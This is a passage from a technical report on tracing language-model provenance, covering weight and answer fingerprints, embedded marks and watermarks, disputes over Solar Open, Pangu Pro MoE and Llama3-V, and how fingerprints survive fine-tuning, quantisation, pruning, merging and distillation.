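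Ko's own company, Sionic AI, published the correction in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. The company recalculated the comparison and added INTELLECT-3, which its developer fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, and Phi-3.5-MoE, which Microsoft developed independently. The table gives the results for the layer with the highest cosine similarity in each pair.

| Pair | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
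|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | in dispute | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air | fine-tuned model and its parent | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and Solar Open | unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and GLM-4.5-Air | unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Two unrelated lists of 4,096 numbers typically have a correlation of about 0.016 by chance, either positive or negative, so a correlation of 0.02 is not evidence of descent. Across all layers, Solar and GLM had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 and an average correlation of 0.013. Sionic AI also paired layers that don't correspond, such as Solar's layer 10 with GLM's layer 30. These mismatched pairs averaged 0.94 and 0.011, almost the same as the matching pairs, whereas descent should make matching layers more similar than mismatched ones.

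The correction removes Ko's evidence, but it doesn't prove that Upstage trained from scratch. The comparison included only one known descendant, INTELLECT-3, which had changed little from its parent. In the deeper layers, fine-tuning had altered only about 0.1% of the scales. A heavily retrained descendant might have a much lower correlation. Sionic AI itself concludes that LayerNorm can't settle the question and recommends stronger methods, such as HuRef.

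Digital Today reports that Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, presented training logs and checkpoints on 2 January to about 70 people from industry and government. The loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors, began high and fell gradually, as it does when training begins with random weights. A model built from GLM's weights would have predicted text well from the start, and its earliest checkpoints would have been the closest to GLM. These records give direct evidence of how training began, which a comparison of finished models can't. But they are only as trustworthy as the company that kept them, so the ministry planned another round of checks.

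One of Kim's arguments was as weak as the accusation. Kim said that because LayerNorm makes up about 0.0004% of Solar's weights, the other 99.9996% were completely different from other models' weights. But Ko had examined only that 0.0004%, so the figure isn't evidence about the rest.

### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B

Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which has several alternative feed-forward blocks in each layer and uses only some of them for any one token. Within days, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, accused Huawei of making it by "upcycling" Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, which means enlarging a trained model and then continuing its training. Writing as the Honest AGI Community, they relied on a test that takes only a few lines of code:

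1. For each layer, compute the standard deviation of all the weights in the query matrix. This gives one number per layer.
2. Rescale the resulting list to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. If the models have different numbers of layers, stretch the shorter list by interpolation.
4. Compute the correlation between the two models' lists, then repeat for the key, value and output matrices.

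Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had correlations of 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973 for the four kinds of matrix, an average of 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most other pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues showed that known descendants, including Qwen1.5-MoE, have almost the same curves as their parents. Qwen1.5-MoE is a good parallel for the alleged origin of Pangu because Alibaba upcycled it from a smaller model.

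They gave no false positive rate, though, and the reference set was too small to estimate one. The 14 models named in their description came from only five developers, and nine of the models were Alibaba's. Correlations within Alibaba's Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so similar training may produce a correlation close to 0.927 even if neither model inherited the other's weights.

The test also reduces each matrix, which contains millions of numbers, to a single number. It then compares the shapes of two short curves, and any two curves that rise with depth will look alike. For example, the lists 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 2, 4, 5 have a correlation of 0.99. Subtracting the average, which exposed the error in the Solar case, doesn't remove a trend that both models share. In the SeedPrints experiments, this test gave an unrelated model a score of 0.950.

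Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, checked the test on a larger scale, with more than 110 pairs of models. Some pairs shared a base model, some came from the same series at different sizes, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, and the rest were independent. Pairs with a shared base scored high, but the scores of same-series and independent pairs overlapped substantially, even around a threshold of 0.92. Chen and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, so their 0.92 may not correspond exactly to Pangu's 0.927.

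Trace, the replacement proposed by Chen and colleagues, uses the square root of the sum of the squared weights in each matrix. If a matrix's weights average about zero, as they usually do, this equals the standard deviation times a constant, which does not affect a correlation. The reported improvement therefore probably comes mostly from adding the feed-forward matrices. AWM, which matches hidden units before comparing weights, gives low scores to both same-series and independent pairs. Chen and colleagues consider this a fault, but it is a strength when testing for descent, because two sizes of a model normally share a recipe but no weights.

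Huawei denied the charge on 5 July. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* quotes Huawei's research lab as saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab acknowledged that some basic components drew on open-source code. That admission has little bearing on the accusation, because developers can share code without sharing weights.

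The accusers' page disappeared from GitHub, a site for sharing code, but The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* found it still readable in a web archive. The GitHub user sweetsky123 posted a copy, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, with further comparisons of the two models' LayerNorm weights and biases (constants that a layer adds to its results). This version acknowledges that a few other models also overlap on the value and output matrices, but it argues that Pangu shows too many coincidences. That argument would be stronger if the coincidences were independent, but most come from applying the same statistic to different parts of the same two models, and a similar training recipe could affect all the parts at once.

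### A re-test of Pangu by matching hidden units

In August 2025 Zhang applied MDIR to the same pair, a test that is much harder to pass by accident. MDIR takes the embeddings of the 101,486 tokens that appear in both vocabularies and calculates the rotation that best maps one model's embeddings onto the other's. It then checks how close this rotation is to a reordering of the hidden units. If one model inherited the other's weights, the rotation should match each of its units to one particular unit of the parent, whereas for unrelated models it should mix all the units together.

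A number c measures the fit. It adds up the entries of the rotation that connect each unit with its partner, under whichever one-to-one pairing gives the highest total. A perfect reordering of n units gives c = n. For a random rotation and a pairing fixed in advance, c would be around 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The method tries every possible pairing, of which there are n! (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), so Zhang multiplies by that number:

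p ≤ n! × exp(−c²/2), approximately.

For Qwen2.5-14B, which has 5,120 hidden units, the formula is informative only when c exceeds about 278. Zhang measured a c of 3,862, which gives a p-value below 10^−3,000,000.

Zhang admits that such p-values overstate the evidence. The calculation assumes infinitely precise numbers, and in an unlucky case rounding errors could halve c, though p would still be below 10^−790,000. The assumption that unrelated models differ by a random rotation is a bigger uncertainty, because Zhang proves it only when one of the models still has its random starting weights. For trained models it has to be tested, and Zhang reports only three pairs of unrelated, well-known models, including DeepSeek-V3 with Kimi K2. None gave a significant result.

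The size of c is more useful than the p-value. Zhang's published figures imply that c reached 75% of its maximum for Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B. It reached 71% for Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the second of which Zhang treats as continued pretraining of the first, and almost 100% for Llama-3.1-8B and its chat version. Pangu's value is therefore in the range of heavily retrained descendants and far from those of unrelated models.

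Zhang concludes that Pangu reuses Qwen's weights. The thousands of matching hidden units are much stronger evidence than the average of 0.927, since coincidence could far more easily produce two similar curves. Huawei's denial came before this test. MDIR gives the same result in whichever order the models are compared, so Zhang inferred the direction of descent from their release dates. Pangu came out about nine months after Qwen2.5-14B.

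### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

The dispute over Llama3-V ended more clearly than the other two. In June 2024, users complained on GitHub that this image-reading model was copied from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. According to Zhang, the telling evidence was that Llama3-V could convert rare ancient Chinese inscriptions into modern characters, which MiniCPM's developers had trained their own model to do.

Zhang classes these inscriptions with planted triggers, and they worked the same way, because an outsider was unlikely to have the same training examples. But the answers weren't random. They were the correct modern characters, so a rival's model trained on the same inscriptions would also have given them. The false positive rate therefore depended on how rare such training data was, which nobody could calculate. Shared mistakes, which Stemma looks for, would have been better evidence. The investigators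 didn't need that figure, because Llama3-V's makers admitted what they had done and withdrew the model.

### Resemblance that comes from shared training data

In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured how alike two models can become by learning from the same text. They gave 250 unfinished prompts, such as "The capital of France is", to 32 open models from nine families and recorded the 20 tokens that each model favoured next, as read from one of its last layers. A pair's score on each prompt is the number of tokens on both models' lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists that share 13 tokens contain 27 different tokens, so the score is 13/27, or 0.48. If they share 7, it is 7/33, or 0.21.

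Some overlap comes from tokens that a model favours whatever the prompt. Wu and colleagues estimated this overlap by comparing the two models' replies to different prompts, then subtracted it. The table gives the average score for each relationship, before and after this correction.

| Relationship | Score | Corrected score | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models trained on identical data | 0.48 | 0.35 | 3 |
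| Fine-tuned model and its documented base | 0.39 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Two sizes of model from one series | 0.38 | 0.28 | 36 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 0.37 | 0.25 | 30 |
| No known connection | 0.22 | 0.17 | 418 |

The Pythia models trained on identical data share no weights, yet they scored higher against each other than fine-tuned models did against their bases. An investigator who took 0.39 as the typical score of a descendant and flagged anything above it would have mistaken these models for descendants.

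The order of the top two rows is uncertain because each contains only three pairs and the correction nearly removes the difference between them. The fine-tuned models were also unusual, since all three were DeepSeek's distilled models, and training on R1's replies changes a model's answers more than ordinary fine-tuning does. Qwen2.5-32B and its standard chat version scored 0.81. Still, the scores of the different groups overlap, and Wu and colleagues advise against using the averages as thresholds for single pairs or as proof on their own.

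The effect of shared data extends beyond Pythia. Wu and colleagues compared the Pythia models with others trained on the same text collection, this time using each model's final output. The Pythia models had a corrected score of 0.43 with RWKV-4, which has a different architecture, and the same score with one another. The Cerebras-GPT models, from another organisation with its own tokenizer, scored 0.35, and unrelated pairs scored 0.15.

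Wu and colleagues also ranked 33 candidate parents by similarity for each of five DeepSeek distilled models. The true base came first once and second four times. In two of those four cases, the model ranked above it was the chat version of the same base. When they removed the true base from the list, a relative from the same developer came first every time. A ranking always puts some candidate first, even when the parent is not on the list.

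An investigator with white-box access can distinguish descent from shared data. Zhang trained four small models, one for each combination of two random seeds and two datasets. Models with the same data but different seeds didn't match on MDIR, while models with the same seed matched even when their data differed. A shared seed is not descent, because neither model inherits anything the other has learned, so an investigator should rule it out. A shared seed is an unlikely explanation for Pangu's match with Qwen, since software assigns starting embeddings by position in the vocabulary and MDIR pairs them by the text of the token. Pangu's vocabulary differs from Qwen's, so shared starting embeddings would mostly belong to different tokens.

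### Controls for a fair test

An investigator should choose the measure, the threshold and the layers before looking at the suspect model. Someone who tries ten independent measures, each with a 1% false positive rate, has a 9.6% chance of at least one false match. Wu and colleagues wrote all 250 prompts before computing any similarity and didn't change them afterwards. An investigator who notices a pair because it had the highest score among hundreds should test it with evidence other than that score.

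The unrelated models in the reference set should resemble the suspect in everything but descent, with a similar size and architecture and, where possible, the same tokenizer and overlapping training data. Models from the same series at other sizes are especially useful because they share a developer's recipe. For Solar, a single unrelated model was enough to discredit the cosine similarity, because it scored as high as the supposed parent. Estimating the error rate of a good measure takes many unrelated models.

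The set also needs known descendants that have changed as much as the suspect model may have. Huawei reported training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, and testing on a lightly fine-tuned chat model can't show whether a test would still recognise a descendant after that much training. Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta pruned and retrained, is a harder and more informative case. If a test misses such models, a low score doesn't rule out descent.

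Comparisons that shouldn't match, such as mismatched layers or replies to different prompts, show how much of a score comes from features that all models share. When judging the remaining difference, the investigator should treat models, rather than pairs, as the unit of evidence. Wu and colleagues shuffled the family labels of their 32 models 10,000 times and recalculated the gap between related and unrelated pairs each time. The real gap was about ten standard deviations above the shuffled average. This supports the method's ability to recognise families overall, but it gives no error rate for an accusation against one model.

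Two weak tests of the same matrices provide weaker evidence than one test of a different kind, so an accuser with access to the weights should follow up a suspicious summary statistic with a method that matches individual hidden units. Showing which model descends from the other requires separate evidence, such as release dates or training records. A developer can prepare this evidence by publishing the hash of each checkpoint in a public log during training. If later accused of copying, the developer can release the early checkpoints so that anyone can check them against the logged hashes and compare them with the supposed parent.

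## Testing identity after fine-tuning, compression and merging

How often a test misses a real descendant depends on what people have done to the model since its release. Alder-Mini, for example, went through fine-tuning, merging and quantisation. Researchers can measure the effect of each change on models whose ancestry is certain:

1. Take a known model, and record its fingerprint or plant a mark in it.
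2. Apply one change to it, or find public models whose makers have applied that change.
3. Check that the altered model still works. If a change ruins the model, it doesn't matter much whether the fingerprint survives it.
4. Score a set of unrelated models, and set the threshold so that 1% of them pass.
5. Count how many of the altered models pass, separately for each change.

The threshold has to be the same for every change, because an investigator won't know which changes a suspect has been through.

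### LeaFBench

Shao and colleagues named their test collection LeaFBench. It covers seven model families, built on Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-2B, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-2-7B. Its 149 models fall into 13 groups:

| Group | Models |
|---|---|
| Base model, unaltered | 6 |
| Chat version | 7 |
| Fine-tuned | 18 |
| Fine-tuned through an adapter (a small set of extra weights) | 9 |
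| Quantised | 9 |
| Merged | 9 |
| Distilled, starting from the family's weights | 7 |
| Chat version with a general system prompt | 14 |
| Chat version with a role-play prompt | 14 |
| Chat version with an instruction to reason step by step | 14 |
| Chat version with other sampling settings | 21 |
| Chat version with retrieved documents added | 7 |
| Chat version with reworded questions or noise in its token scores | 14 |

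The last six groups, 84 models in all, are the seven chat versions run with different settings. Their weights are unchanged, so a fingerprint taken from the weights is almost certain to match.

Four of the eight methods need white-box access: HuRef, REEF, the standard-deviation test from the Pangu accusation, and Gradient, which compares how the models' weights would shift in response to the same input. The other four use replies: LLMmap; MET, a statistical test of whether two sets of replies come from the same source; SEF, which averages the meaning of the replies; and TRAP, which searches for an odd prompt that makes the source model give a chosen number.

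| Method | Access | AUC | Descendants found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | white-box | 0.995 | 99.2% |
| HuRef | white-box | 0.994 | 94.3% |
| REEF | white-box | 0.896 | 63.4% |
| Gradient | white-box | 0.798 | 37.4% |
| MET | black-box | 0.654 | 35.6% |
| SEF | black-box | 0.581 | 28.2% |
| LLMmap | black-box | 0.632 | 25.3% |
| TRAP | black-box | 0.712 | 22.7% |

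The standard-deviation test's top score should not restore confidence in it, because the test tends to confuse two sizes of model from one series, and LeaFBench has only one such combination, the two sizes of Qwen2.5. The benchmark's seven families form only 21 pairs, so the 1% false positive rate is based on little variety. The test also separated related from unrelated models less clearly than HuRef did, with average scores 1.7 units of spread apart, against 3.2 for HuRef.

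The ranking of methods also depends on the measure. TRAP has the highest AUC of the black-box methods but finds the fewest descendants at a 1% false-positive rate, because AUC gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use for an accusation. Accuracy is even less informative. Only about one LeaFBench pair in seven is related, so a test that always reported "unrelated" would be right about 86% of the time, compared with 84.4% for LLMmap.

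The next table gives the AUC for each group of altered weights.

| Method | Base | Chat | Fine-tuned | Adapter | Quantised | Merged | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| HuRef | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| REEF | 0.987 | 0.991 | 0.843 | 0.986 | 0.851 | 0.936 | 0.843 |
| Gradient | 0.882 | 0.888 | 0.731 | 0.772 | 0.749 | 0.818 | 0.886 |
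| TRAP | 0.586 | 0.757 | 0.619 | 0.661 | 0.743 | 0.670 | 0.567 |
| MET | 0.770 | 0.725 | 0.505 | 0.509 | 0.589 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| LLMmap | 0.627 | 0.682 | 0.535 | 0.566 | 0.551 | 0.579 | 0.515 |
| SEF | 0.618 | 0.631 | 0.542 | 0.532 | 0.534 | 0.578 | 0.516 |

The two methods that read weights directly lost almost no accuracy. On fine-tuned models, the black-box methods did little better than guessing. Newer black-box methods, such as Stemma, did better in their developers' own tests.

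Changing the settings did less harm than changing the weights. The black-box methods' AUC ranged from 0.568 for SEF with retrieved documents to 0.767 for TRAP with reworded questions or noise.

These methods also did much better when the source was a chat model. TRAP's AUC was between 0.776 and 0.889 for chat sources and between 0.504 and 0.707 for base models. Shao and colleagues think this is because base models give more random replies. The make-up of LeaFBench probably contributes too, because 12 of the models to find for a chat source are that same chat model with other settings, whereas for a base source those 12 have had chat training.

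### A later comparison on the same models

Zhang and colleagues, who developed SELF, tested it on the 65 LeaFBench models with distinct weights. At a false positive rate of 1%, SELF detected 97.9% of the descendants, HuRef 88.8% and REEF 62.7%. HuRef and SELF had nearly equal AUCs (0.987 and 0.986), so they differ only at a strict threshold.

HuRef's 88.8% is lower than its 94.3% in the original test, but the two figures are probably consistent. If a model counts as related to both the base and the chat version in its family, LeaFBench has 279 related pairs, 156 of which involve the 84 models with unchanged weights. If HuRef found all 156, it needed to find only about 87% of the other 123 to reach 94.3% overall. The same calculation gives about 98% for the standard-deviation test, about the same as SELF. Zhang and colleagues left the standard-deviation test out of their comparison.

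### Fine-tuning and continued pretraining

LeaFBench doesn't separate light fine-tuning from training on hundreds of billions of tokens. Zhang and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with six descendants that cover this range. SELF classifies a model as a descendant when the distance is below 24.

| Descendant | Tokens of further training | HuRef's token-based score | SELF distance |
|---|---|---|---|
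| Llama-2-finance-7B | 5 million | 0.995 | 0.85 |
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 370 million | 0.995 | 0.86 |
| WizardMath-7B | 1.8 billion | 0.999 | 0.46 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B | 13 billion | 0.500 | 1.21 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 500 billion | 0.255 | 12.66 |
| Llemma-7B | 700 billion | 0.226 | 12.71 |

The HuRef scores come from an earlier paper. The last two are well above the 0.02 that Tang and colleagues measured, but the score falls sharply in both sets.

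SELF still works after fine-tuning because its distance grows roughly in proportion to the change in the weights. In the first eight layers, the training that produced CodeLlama moved the query weights 13 to 20 times as far as Meta's chat training did. CodeLlama's SELF distance from Llama-2-7B was 12.66, about 15 times the chat model's 0.82. If that proportion held, a developer would have to change the weights about twice as much as CodeLlama's training did to reach the threshold. Some fine-tuned models already come close, such as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, at 20.98 from its base.

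Embedded marks differ in that fine-tuning erases some triggers and leaves others intact. Nasery and colleagues put 1,024 marks into Llama-3.1-8B and then fine-tuned it on Alpaca, a general set of 52,000 instructions. With Perinucleus replies, 97.1% of the marks survived. The precautions that protect the model's quality cut this to 77%. Of the marks with randomly chosen replies, 39.8% survived without the precautions and 8.9% with them.

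A developer can still identify a model after losing some of its marks. When Nasery and colleagues planted 8,192 marks, more than 60% survived fine-tuning. A developer who tested 100 of them would expect about 60 matches, far more than chance could explain.

The kind of fine-tuning affects how many marks survive, as does the amount. Each tenfold increase in the number of Alpaca examples erased about as many marks as the one before. Fine-tuning on mathematics problems erased fewer marks than Alpaca did, even with four times as many examples. Nasery and colleagues suggest that mathematics prompts look less like the triggers, so learning from them interferes less. They found no good way to predict which marks a model would forget, so a developer can't choose only the durable ones.

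Rehearsal helps. When Nasery and colleagues simulated a round of fine-tuning while planting the marks, survival without the precautions rose from 97.1% to 99.3%.

Gloaguen and colleagues report that they detected their French watermark in every trial after fine-tuning, quantisation and pruning. This 100% detection rate is not directly comparable with the 77% for Perinucleus, which is the share of individual marks that survived and is easily enough to detect the model.

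### Quantisation and pruning

Quantisation barely affects a weight fingerprint. SELF measured a distance of 0.004 from the original Qwen2.5-7B for its 4-bit and 8-bit versions, and 0.63 for the chat version.

Pruning is a harder case, and LeaFBench doesn't cover it. Zhang and colleagues found that three versions of Llama-2-7B with individual weights set to zero were at a distance of between 2.8 and 3.1 from the original. Removing whole rows and columns had a larger effect, and the version cut to 1.3 billion weights only just passed. Further pretraining reduced its distance from 23.25 to 16.81, but HuRef's token-based score fell from 0.49 to 0.35, indicating less similarity to the original. It isn't clear why the two methods disagree.

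Zhang and colleagues also pruned Llama-2-7B progressively. With a quarter of it removed, the model predicted text worse than a much older type of network, but SELF still identified it. Pruning alone is therefore a poor way to hide a model's origin. Long retraining after pruning makes identification harder, as Meta's Llama-3.2-1B shows.

The most direct evidence on triggers comes from *MERGEPRINT* (Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues, 2025), which presents a mark designed to survive merging and compares it with two older methods. The table gives the share of replies that contained the expected answer.

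| Change | TRAP | Instructional fingerprint ("hedgehog") | MergePrint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Quantisation to 8 bits | 79% | 100% | 100% |
| Smallest 20% of weights removed | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Smallest 50% of weights removed | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| Smallest 60% of weights removed | 0% | 0% | 0% |

TRAP uses a prompt that exploits a model's existing quirks rather than a planted trigger, and small changes to the weights can remove those quirks. Gloaguen and colleagues report that quantisation, pruning, fine-tuning or a new system prompt often made older kinds of planted trigger undetectable. When Nasery and colleagues tested the effect of system prompts by wrapping each trigger in extra instructions, the share of triggers that drew the planted response fell from 99.2% to 55.1%. Planting the triggers with a variety of system prompts brought it back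 to 98.5%.

### What averaging does to a fingerprint

Merging is the one change that brings in weights from elsewhere. Treat all of a model's weights as one long list of numbers, and suppose that two unrelated models, A and B, have lists of the same length (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). The cosine similarity of unrelated lists is about 0. A merge that gives A the weight α is αA + (1 − α)B, and its cosine similarity with A is

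α / √(α² + (1 − α)²).

The numerator is the part of the merge that points in A's direction, and the denominator is the length of the merge. The result is 0.5 / √0.5, or 0.71, in an equal merge and 0.1 / √0.82, or 0.11, if A contributes one tenth.

People usually merge models fine-tuned from the same base, such as Alder-Law and Alder-Code, whose hidden units still correspond. They seldom merge unrelated models, because averaging units that don't correspond produces noise.

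The arithmetic changes in that case. Suppose fine-tuning changed each sibling's weights by 10% of the length of Alder's weight vector, in unrelated directions. The table compares a merge of two siblings with one of its parents and with a third sibling that was not merged.

| Share of the first parent | Unrelated parents: similarity to the first | Siblings: similarity to the first | Siblings: similarity to one left out |
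|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.995 | 0.992 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.992 | 0.991 |

Alder's fingerprint survives almost perfectly at any share. But a parent that contributed a tenth scores 0.992 and an uninvolved sibling scores 0.991, a gap too small to rely on. An investigator who has the base model can do better by first subtracting its weights from those of every other model. This leaves only the changes made in fine-tuning. If these changes are unrelated, the original formula applies and again gives 0.71 and 0.11. Subtraction works only if the merge has had little further training.

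The published results show the same pattern. EvoLLM-JP-7B is a merge of three models derived from Mistral-7B. Zhang and colleagues measured its SELF distance from each parent as 2.11, 2.15 and 2.19. These distances correctly show that the models are related, but the team didn't test another Mistral-7B derivative outside the merge, which might have come just as close.

### Marks that identify each parent

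Separate marks can distinguish siblings. If the law firm and the software house each plant their own trigger, Alder-Mix may respond to both. A mark that Alder's developer planted in the base model should also survive the merge, since both siblings have it and averaging them doesn't weaken it.

A mark that only one parent carries does get diluted. Nasery and colleagues merged their marked Llama-3.1-8B with Meta's chat version of the same model and counted how many of the 1,024 marks were left:

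| Share of the marked model | Marks left |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 95.1% |
| 0.7 | 86.2% |
| 0.5 | 61.1% |
| 0.2 | 10.6% |
| 0.1 | 4.5% |

A match of 10.6% is below the one third that the false positive formula allows for an unrelated model. To make a case from a match that low, a developer would need to measure unmarked relatives and show that their match rates are close to zero.

Yamabe and colleagues used rehearsal to protect their mark. Suppose the owner fine-tuned a public base model with weights θ_b to get θ_o. A merge in which the owner's model has the share α contains only that fraction of the changes made in fine-tuning, so they simulated one as

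θ_b + α(θ_o − θ_b), with α = 0.1.

They then adjusted θ_o until this weakened model gave the chosen reply. Beforehand, they searched for a trigger that already made the reply fairly likely, so the weights needed less adjustment. Planting the mark took under ten minutes and hardly affected the model's benchmark scores.

MergePrint marked WizardMath-7B with the reply "transformer" and merged it with Llama-2-7B's chat version by several methods. The merged model still gave the reply when WizardMath's share was only 0.1, while the "hedgehog" mark and TRAP nearly disappeared at shares of 0.5 or less. The "hedgehog" result conflicts with an earlier study, cited by Nasery and colleagues, that found this type of mark relatively robust to merging. Without the merge rehearsal, MergePrint's own mark almost never produced its reply until the share reached 0.9.

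In another test, Yamabe and colleagues gave WizardMath and the chat model different marks and merged both with a third model, Vicuna. When the three models had equal shares, both marks responded every time. When WizardMath's share was one tenth, its mark still responded in at least 93% of attempts, with the rate depending on the merging method. A weight fingerprint couldn't provide this kind of evidence for EvoLLM-JP.

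The mark does not always survive merging. When models with 3 billion weights were merged by plain averaging and the marked model had a one-tenth share, the mark appeared in only 60% of attempts. The researchers also merged models one at a time into the marked one with TIES, which discards small and conflicting changes, and the mark disappeared when they added Swallow-7B. Swallow is Llama 2 with further pretraining in Japanese, so its changes were probably large enough to override the mark.

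Planting several marks makes it more likely that at least one still responds after merging, though by less than Yamabe and colleagues calculate. With 20 marks, the average response rate was 83% when the marked model made up one tenth of the merge. From this they calculate the chance that all 20 fail as (1 − 0.83)^20, or about 4 in 10^16. That assumes the marks fail independently, but in an equal merge 16 of the 20 responded every time while "House" and "Lamp" never did, so failure depends on the particular mark.

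### A merge with only a little TinyLlama

The hardest case for SELF in LeaFBench was dot-v2.7, a merge that includes TinyLlama. SELF missed it, and Zhang and colleagues report that the other methods they ran, HuRef and REEF, did too. They attribute the misses to TinyLlama's very small share of the merge.

Not every test missed dot-v2.7. The standard-deviation test had an AUC of 1.000 on merged models, so it must have ranked dot-v2.7 above essentially all the unrelated pairs. Its AUC was below 1.000 for only one source, TinyLlama (0.877), and only one group, fine-tuned models, so it probably ranked a fine-tuned TinyLlama below some unrelated pairs.

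It's also debatable whether missing dot-v2.7 is an error. Shao and colleagues require a derived model to inherit a substantial share of its weights, but they label dot-v2.7 a TinyLlama descendant regardless of the share. If TinyLlama contributed only a few percent, a negative result may be the better answer under their own definition. A licensor whose terms cover any use of the weights would still count it as an error, and would find a mark that responds at low shares more useful than a similarity score.

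### People who want to avoid detection

People fine-tune, compress and merge models for ordinary reasons, and a fingerprint that survives these changes may not survive a deliberate attempt to hide a model's origin. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), by Nasery, Contente and colleagues, examined such attempts against black-box methods. According to Shao and colleagues, it found that determined adversaries could get past existing checks with little loss of quality. Nasery also worked on the Perinucleus marks, so the criticism comes partly from within the field.

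Weight fingerprints seem harder to evade. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to move its SELF fingerprint, and the model's predictions became very poor while the fingerprint was still at a distance of less than 17 from the original. They were testing their own method, and other attackers may find better ways to change the fingerprint.

### Results by change

The table covers only ordinary changes. The last column needs no experiment because any change to the files invalidates a signature. However, the maker of a derived model can sign a statement that it descends from the original. Blank cells mean these studies report no separate result.

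| Change | Weight fingerprints | Answer fingerprints | Embedded marks | Original signature on the files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | AUC of 0.98 for HuRef and standard deviations | AUC of 0.51 to 0.62 | 77% of 1,024 Perinucleus marks left; French watermark always detected | Fails |
| Continued pretraining | SELF works after 700 billion tokens; HuRef's token-based score collapses | | | Fails |
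| Quantisation | AUC of 1.00 for HuRef and standard deviations | AUC of 0.53 to 0.74 | MergePrint and "hedgehog" marks intact at 8 bits | Fails |
| Pruning | SELF works, narrowly in the hardest case | TRAP fails once half the weights are gone | MergePrint works with 50% of weights removed, fails at 60% | Fails |
| Merging with a sibling | Base model recognised, siblings hard to tell apart | AUC of 0.57 to 0.67 | MergePrint works at a share of one tenth; 4.5% of Perinucleus marks left | Fails |
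| New prompts or sampling settings | Unaffected | AUC of 0.57 to 0.77 | 55% of Perinucleus marks respond, or 98.5% with preparation | Passes |

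## Tracing a model trained on another model's outputs

Comparing weights can't connect Birch to Alder-Mix, because the start-up gave Birch random initial weights and then trained it on Alder-Mix's replies. If a distiller starts from an existing model instead, the comparison identifies that model, which may be unrelated to the teacher.

The same happened when Wu and colleagues compared answers instead of weights. DeepSeek's five distilled models started from Alibaba's or Meta's weights and learned from R1's replies, and TokenPrint ranked the documented base first or second for all of them. For the model with 7 billion weights, it correctly ranked Qwen2.5-Math-7B first, a version that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics, with a score 1.27 times the runner-up's. Anyone going by tokenizer and size would have picked a different model.

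None of the five rankings could have identified the teacher, R1, because it wasn't among the 33 candidates. Wu and colleagues looked for DeepSeek's influence in a separate experiment with DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek developed R1 from. They sent their 250 prompts to V3's online service, sampled the first token of its reply 24 times for each prompt, and measured how often 13 other chat models chose V3's usual first token.

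| Model | Agreement with DeepSeek-V3 | Trained on R1's replies? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B | 0.86 | no |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 0.85 | no |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 14B | 0.85 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | no |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.79 | yes |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.77 | yes |
| Phi-4 | 0.73 | no |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | no |
| Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 to 0.66 | no |

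R1's students did not stand out as a group (p = 0.13). Qwen3 and InternLM, which also come from Chinese developers, agreed with V3 at least as often as the students did. However, the Llama student agreed with V3 ten points more often than its starting model, Llama-3.1-8B. Two percentages from 250 prompts typically differ by about 4 points by chance, so the shift is probably real, although it comes from a single pair. Only an investigator who knows the starting model can detect this shift, so when the weights are available, it makes sense to identify that model first and then measure how far the student's answers have moved from its answers towards the suspected teacher's.

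### A watermark that passes into the student

A developer can prepare for distillation by watermarking all of its model's output. A student trained on the marked text picks up some of the watermark's preference for green tokens. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) calls this effect radioactivity, a term taken from earlier work on images that leave a trace in any classifier trained on them.

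The chat version of Llama-2-7B wrote 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens, using a watermark that made a quarter of the vocabulary green at each step. Llama-1-7B was then fine-tuned on mixtures of this text and unmarked examples in varying proportions. Meta had pretrained the two models on different data, so the result doesn't depend on a shared base model.

Running the ordinary watermark test on the student's replies works badly. The green list at each position depends on the two preceding tokens, and the lists for different pairs are unrelated. The student therefore learns a preference only after pairs that it saw in marked text, and most of what it writes contains other pairs. Sander and colleagues concentrated the test on the useful pairs in two ways:

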